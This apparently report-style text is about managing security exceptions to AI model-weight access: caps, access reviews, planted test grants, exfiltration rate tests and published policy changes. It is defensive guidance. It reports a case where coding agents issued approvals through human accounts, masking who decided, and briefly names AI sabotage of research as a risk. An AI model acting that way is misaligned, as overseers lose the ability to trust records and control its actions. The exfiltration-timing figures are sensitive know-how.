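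Under Thurgood's policy, if a team miscategorizes errors that would have put its service over budget, it has to act as though the service had gone over. By the same logic, an unregistered path should count against the exception budget from the day it opened. Applied strictly, this would punish whoever reports one, so the developer could count paths that teams report themselves against a small central reserve, and paths that a scan finds against the budget of the team that made them.

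Scarce places can also lead to **hoarding**, where a team that has finished its work keeps its grant in case it can't get another. Renewals rise while use falls, and the average lifetime in Little's law goes up even though the number of requests hasn't changed. Closing any grant that nobody has used for a week prevents most of this. Charging teams for each day their wide paths stay open might also help. Google reports a similar effect with its storage systems, where internal users who were shown the cost of each level of service chose the cheapest one that met their needs.

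**Raising the cap.** Google notes that a team struggling to launch features may choose to loosen its reliability target, which enlarges the budget. That can be the right decision, as can raising an exception cap when a developer doubles in size. The danger is a cap that follows demand. If the developer starts at 25 and raises the cap by 20 percent each quarter, each increase looks modest, but the cap reaches 52 open grants after a year and about 75 after eighteen months, more than the uncapped developer accumulated in two years. On the earlier assumption of 0.5 percent per path, the yearly chance of a compromise would rise from about 12 percent to 31 percent over those eighteen months.

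The pattern is easy to see in a list of past caps. Each increase comes soon after the total reaches the limit, the reason given is always current demand, and nobody proposes a decrease. Requests from senior staff can make it worse. Barracuda comments, without giving figures, that organisations are more likely to grant exceptions to more senior executives.

Raising the cap should therefore require the agreement of everyone who set the original, a written estimate of the added risk, and an end date after which the old cap returns. Anthropic follows a similar practice for the security goals in its roadmap. In May 2026 the company moved the deadline for one set of research projects from 15 May to 30 September and published the change, explaining that it wanted the staff for more urgent security work. It also promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to achieve it. A developer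 that applied the same rule to its exception cap would have to explain in writing why it could not close enough old grants to stay within the limit.

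## Reviewing exceptions and testing whether the policy still holds

A developer can stay under a cap of 25 open grants even if several are unneeded. Automatic expiry ends most unneeded access, but a cautious owner can keep renewing a grant, and some permissions never had an end date. Someone therefore has to check the remaining access and decide what to keep, which security teams call an access review. Regulators have long required banks, hospitals and listed companies to run these reviews, with discouraging results.

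### Why reviewers approve almost everything

In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten experienced specialists in Germany how much of the access in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive. The average estimate was 22.8 percent. They also cite a case study of an organisation whose reviewers revoked 1.2 percent. If the 22.8 percent estimate holds for that organisation and every revocation was correct, its reviewers removed about one unneeded permission in nineteen. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different sources.

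The reviewers are often department heads, and in a large organisation several hundred of them may have to review more than 100,000 permissions between them. They may not understand the permissions' names. Reviewing is not their main job, but they have to do it repeatedly, and a new round sometimes starts before they have finished the last. Some access that looks odd is legitimate, for example when one person covers for a colleague on leave. *To authorize or not authorize*, an interview study led by Pooya Jaferian, identified most of these difficulties in 2014. Reviewers also know that they may get complaints if they remove access but won't if they leave it in place.

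Baumer and colleagues then tested whether the design of the form matters. They gave 102 participants, mostly students of business computing and IT security, a fictional marketing department with three teams and a page describing what each team did. One version of the form preselected approval for every permission, another preselected removal, and a third preselected nothing. The preselected choice significantly changed how much participants revoked and saved them time and frustration. However, the researchers concluded that improving decisions overall would take more than a default. The participants also didn't have to deal with angry colleagues, so the effect may be weaker in a real company.

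Giving reviewers more information also helps. Jaferian's study found that they need to know the user's job and how the user got access. His group built a review screen, AuthzMap, that showed them this. *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, a summary by his laboratory, LERSSE, reports that in most scenarios reviews were more efficient with AuthzMap than with two designs already in use.

An AI developer that follows the earlier advice has a large advantage over these organisations because it has only about 17 open grants to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews take less than three hours.

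### A review that ends in a decision

The nightly test from the earlier example shows why a reviewer needs several facts about a grant. The test's service account still reads the weights every night, months after the engineer found the fault she was looking for.

| What the reviewer sees | The nightly test's grant |
|---|---|
| Last use | Last night, by the service account |
| Current owner | Nobody; the engineer left in the spring and her deputy has changed teams |
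| Original purpose | Find out why the model gave garbled answers on new chips; solved on day four |
| Cost of removal | The test stops until someone rewrites it as a reviewed job, about a day's work |

The last three rows are good reasons to close the access, though a reviewer who saw only the first row would keep it. The last row also shows whom to warn. The people who want to keep the access should write the estimate of what harm removal would do, since they know the work. If nobody writes it, probably no user cares about the access.

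The reviewer can close the grant, replace it with something narrower or renew it. To renew it, she should have to write a sentence explaining why the access is still needed and choose a new end date. The request should then go to two approvers, like any new grant. The form should have no button for approving the whole list. If nobody decides within five working days, the access ends.

Closing access when no one answers the notice applies the finding about defaults in the safer direction. It will sometimes cut off someone who needs the access, so the notice should go to the deputy as well as the owner, and the closure should happen on a weekday morning. A person should still have to approve destroying an encryption key.

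Software can collect the four facts, but a person has to decide, and the records may not show whether one did. *Who Approved This?* (2026) studied a financial technology start-up where coding agents worked through human accounts. While the company enforced approval before code could enter its main branch, agents issued every approval that came from the author's own account. The records correctly showed which account had approved which version of the code, but not who had decided. An AI developer should give each agent its own identity, so that an agent's recommendation to renew a grant cannot be recorded as a manager's approval.

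### How often to review

Two official rules call for periodic review. Signatories of the EU's *Code of Practice* agree to authorise only the people and software that need access to unreleased weights, and to check this at least every six months. Control SC-7(4) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) covers connections to outside telecommunications services. According to the text in SPARTA's *SC-7(4)*, a page on a spacecraft security site, an organisation must document each exception to its traffic rules, including why it is needed and for how long. It must also review the exceptions and remove those "no longer supported by an explicit mission or business need". Whoever wants to keep an exception therefore has to justify it, much as they would if exceptions were closed when nobody responded.

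NIST lets each organisation choose how often to review. According to Cloudaware's copy of the requirements, FedRAMP requires a review at least every 180 days and whenever a change in the threat warrants one.

The Code's check covers permissions and SC-7(4) covers routes, but neither clause sets an interval for checking credentials or stored copies. A developer could therefore comply fully with both and still leave a storage bucket of converted weights unexamined for years.

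To see what six months allows, take the developer from the budget example, whose staff forget 0.6 grants a week. Over 26 weeks that makes 15.6 forgotten grants. Suppose each review finds 70 percent of those open at the time. The number open just before a review settles where each review removes as many as the previous half-year added:

number just before a review = forgotten per interval ÷ share found = 15.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 22

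About 7 remain just after the review, and the number climbs back to 22 over the next six months. Other intervals work out as follows:

| Interval | Share found | Open just after a review | Open just before the next | Average time a forgotten grant stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 70% | 7 | 22 | 24 weeks |
| Three months | 70% | 3 | 11 | 12 weeks |
| One month | 70% | 1 | 4 | 4 weeks |
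| One month | 30% | 6 | 9 | 12 weeks |

The last row accounts for monthly reviewers getting bored and missing more. Even if each monthly review found less than half the share of forgotten grants that a thorough six-monthly review finds, those grants would stay open for half as long. Monthly reviews close forgotten grants sooner on average as long as each review finds more than about one in six.

If reviewers are as ineffective as those in the case study, neither interval helps much. If they remove one forgotten grant in nineteen at each review, about 55 would still be open after two years and four reviews, compared with 62 with no reviews. Monthly reviews of the same quality would leave about 34.

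Some evidence suggests that frequent checks can crowd out thorough ones. Anthropic once required itself to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, but after one round finished three days late, it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). Its public safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), adds that the shorter interval had pushed teams towards frequent tests at the expense of more thorough ones. But these tests take weeks of skilled work, while reading 17 grant records takes an afternoon, so monthly reviews seem better for a developer with a short list. A developer with thousands of old permissions should shorten the list first, because reviewing all of them monthly would become the bored ritual that Baumer and colleagues describe.

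The calculation also assumes that a grant missed in one review is as likely as any other to be found in the next. If the missing 30 percent are grants that never appear on the reviewers' list, reviewing more often will not find them. They would accumulate at about nine a year, and 19 would be open after two years whether the reviews were monthly or half-yearly. Staff can find these grants only through evidence from outside the list, such as the storage scans and key-use logs that they compare with the copy registry.

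Some events should prompt a review of a grant before the next scheduled one. The clearest are the owner's departure, the end of the project, and the arrival of a more capable model in a location the grant covers. Permission to read the conversion bucket, for example, became more dangerous with each release.

### Turning repeated exceptions into tools

Reviewers can also use the grant records to identify missing tools. If staff keep requesting raw access for the same task, the narrow interface probably lacks a function for it.

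Suppose a developer approves 78 grants in three months, 14 of them for the same purpose. Each time the conversion team makes a four-bit version of a model, an engineer copies the original and converted weights to a debugging machine to measure how much precision each layer has lost. These 14 grants last 20 days each on average, so they take up about three of the 25 places under the cap at any time.

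The security team and the conversion team could build one function to replace these exceptions. An engineer would enter the registry numbers of two stored copies, and a program inside the protected environment would compare them and return one error figure per layer, or about 400 bytes for a 100-layer model. Comparing every possible pair among 500 stored versions would return about 50 MB in total, a tiny fraction of the size of one model.

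The function must accept only copies made by the developer's own tools. Someone who could submit any file they chose could change it a little at a time, watch the error figure and work out the real weights. The *Code of Practice* commits signatories to have a security team review any software interface with access to the weights, or to run automated security reviews of its code. This function deserves more review effort than any one of the 14 approvals, because it will stay open to everybody.

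A simple rule is to send the third request for the same purpose within three months to the team that builds the interface, with a date by which the team must either build a function for that task or explain why it can't. Once the function works, approvers should stop granting raw access for the task, or engineers will keep using the scripts they know. A function won't solve every repeated request. A developer that moves data centres twice a year needs a well-rehearsed migration procedure, and researchers who study a model's inner workings may have a different question each time.

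Anthropic has published similar plans. In October 2024 it said it intended to give researchers robust, easy-to-use tools that don't require direct access to the weights, end persistent high-privilege access, and grant temporary access with only the permissions needed. It described these plans as non-binding.

Each new function also widens the interface slightly. After twenty additions, users may be able to combine functions in ways that no reviewer considered, so the regular review should cover functions as well as grants and remove any function that nobody uses.

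### Planted grants and dummy weights

The figures above depend heavily on the share of forgotten grants that reviewers find, and a developer can measure that share. Someone outside the review team plants grants that look abandoned, such as one for an engineer who has left or a project that has finished, then counts how many the review closes. Airport security tests screeners the same way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they watch.

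Every planted grant should lead only to worthless files, so that a forgotten one does no harm. The tester needs a private list of the plants and their end dates. The plants should include leftover permissions, credentials, routes and copies, since reviewers may be good at finding one kind and miss another. They should also be about as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange because the real ones that nobody has found are the hardest to find. The test will therefore tend to overstate how well reviewers find real ones.

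If the developer plants 20 grants over a year and reviewers close 14, they have found 70 percent. With so few grants, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48 to 86 percent. Under six-monthly reviews, the number of forgotten grants would then peak at between 18 and 32. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish a working review from one that removes one grant in nineteen.

The outbound limit needs its own test. NIST control SC-7(10) calls for organisations to prevent the unauthorised removal of data and to test this at intervals they choose. For model weights, a tester can create a file of random numbers with the size and structure of a real model, add it to the registry so that the normal alarms apply, and, with written authorisation, try to move it out.

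The developer can test a rate limit set at RAND's SL4 by sending out a 1 GB piece of the dummy file. For a 2 TB model the limit is about 3 kB per second, so the piece should take nearly four days to leave. If it arrives the same afternoon, data is getting past the limit. The tester should also send pieces over several permitted paths at once to check that the limit covers their total.

The test of a fast route opened under an exception measures how quickly the developer reacts. Suppose an alarm goes off after five minutes and an engineer closes the route ten minutes later. At 10 Gbit/s, about 1.1 TB will have left, more than half the model and over five times the size of a compressed copy. To stop a thief before 200 GB has left, the developer has to detect and cut off the transfer within 160 seconds. People can't do that reliably at night, so a fast route needs an automatic cut-off that triggers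 when the transfer exceeds what the grant allows or goes to the wrong destination.

One senior person should know about each test and be able to reach the tester, so that the security team doesn't shut down the public service because someone copied a test file of random numbers. Everyone else should learn of the test afterwards. If the team knows the date, the test only shows that people can respond to an alarm they expect.

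Dummy weights are also useful between tests, because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them and any attempt deserves investigation. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included decoys, such as fake model weights, to reveal unauthorised access.

Approvers need testing too, since a thief may find it easier to fool one of them than to get past the network's security. The *Code of Practice* calls for periodic "personnel integrity testing" without describing it. One useful test would be to send an approver a fake request for emergency access at 3 a.m. and see whether they call the requester back on a known number. The developer should use the results to improve the procedure. If it punishes approvers who fail, they will start to refuse genuine emergency requests.

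### Figures an auditor should ask for

The written procedure requires every grant to have an owner and an end date, so an auditor who reads only the procedure will conclude that every grant has them. These figures give a better idea of what happens in practice. The example answers come from the imaginary developer with 17 open grants.

| Figure | Example answer | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
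| Open grants and the age of the oldest | 17; the oldest is 41 days old | The developer reports only an average age |
| Grants past their end date without proof of closure | 1 | Any of them includes a fast route |
| Decisions in the last review | 6 closed, 9 renewed, 2 closed on silence | Reviewers renewed nearly everything |
| Purposes with three or more grants in three months | 1 | The same purposes appear every quarter |
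| Planted grants that reviewers closed | 14 of 20 | Fewer than half, or nobody planted any |
| Dummy data that left before the cut-off | 10 GB in 8 seconds | More than a compressed copy of the model |
| Systems holding weights where the rules do not apply | 2 old test clusters | "None", with no record of a search |
| Changes to the rules and the cap in the past year | 1, with written reasons | Changes that follow a failed check |

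The auditor should choose the sample of grants herself, because a developer will naturally pick tidy ones. She should then trace each grant through the access-control system, the firewall and the storage service.

The question about systems where the rules do not apply may matter most. At the financial technology start-up, every change that entered the main branch while the company enforced its rules had an approval and a completed check on record. *Who Approved This?* traced the changes without such evidence to cases where somebody had switched enforcement off, a script had misread the evidence, or the code had gone into a branch that no rule protected. An auditor who sampled only enforced changes would have found no missing evidence. An auditor at an AI developer could make the same mistake by sampling only grants from the official request system.

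### When the policy itself changes

Exceptions weaken a policy without changing its text. A rule may still require that no employee can read the weights directly, while thirty employees can do so under old grants. No single decision produced that result, and an outsider can't discover it by reading the rule. A developer can also weaken its policy openly by publishing a new version with weaker commitments.

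In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. A footnote defines sophisticated insiders, regardless of skill, as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request time-limited access. That definition includes anyone who holds a grant for raw access or is entitled to request one.

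Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. The main danger at this level was that models could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. That danger requires many people to have an unguarded model, which the company thought more likely to happen through jailbreaks than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. Theft was mostly irrelevant to the other danger at this level, an AI system sabotaging the company's research from within.

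One weakness of the first argument is that a single employee who posted the weights online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA, would also put an unguarded model in many people's hands. Anthropic's case therefore depends on its few privileged employees being very unlikely to do so. In the new wording, the company no longer claimed that its safeguards would stop this kind of insider. The change doesn't show that it removed any safeguard, and it kept its rule that two people must authorise access to the weights.

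Outsiders can dispute the decision because Anthropic published the date, the old and new wording, and the reasons. That makes an open change much better than gradual erosion, even for people who think the change was wrong. The change also makes later audits easier to pass, since auditors normally check a company against its current rules. Auditors should therefore also read the earlier versions and ask whether the company's current practice would have met them.

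Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version effective from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), again mentions malicious insiders with the highest level of access, in its recommendations for the whole industry once models can automate AI research. The company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

The same version contains the closest thing to a public duty to report exceptions. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report describing its current safeguards. The next report must discuss noteworthy cases in which the company departed from that description, even temporarily, and how they affected risk. A two-week route around the outbound limit could fall under this rule. However, the company decides what is noteworthy and may remove sensitive details from the public version, though it promises to say when it has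 done so.

### What outside assessors check

The *Code of Practice* calls for regular security reviews by independent outsiders, but only where a developer's own expertise is inadequate. It also calls for frequent red-teaming, in which specialists attack the developer's systems with permission.

OpenAI lists red-teaming, penetration tests and two standard forms of outside assurance, an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type II audits. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests over a period of months whether the controls a company has described worked. Such an audit helps with exceptions only if the company's description covers them. OpenAI does not say how often it holds its regular reviews of who has access to the weights.

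Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the results were good. Separate reviewers assess whether a Risk Report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is and whether the company was right to withhold what it did. Anthropic must obtain a Risk Report review when the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out important information, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for one. These reviewers work from the report, so they would learn of a forgotten route to the weights only if Anthropic had found it and written it down.

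Neither company's published description mentions the number of open exceptions, the age of the oldest one, or the result of a test with planted grants. An outside assessor could ask for all three without learning where any copy of the weights is stored.
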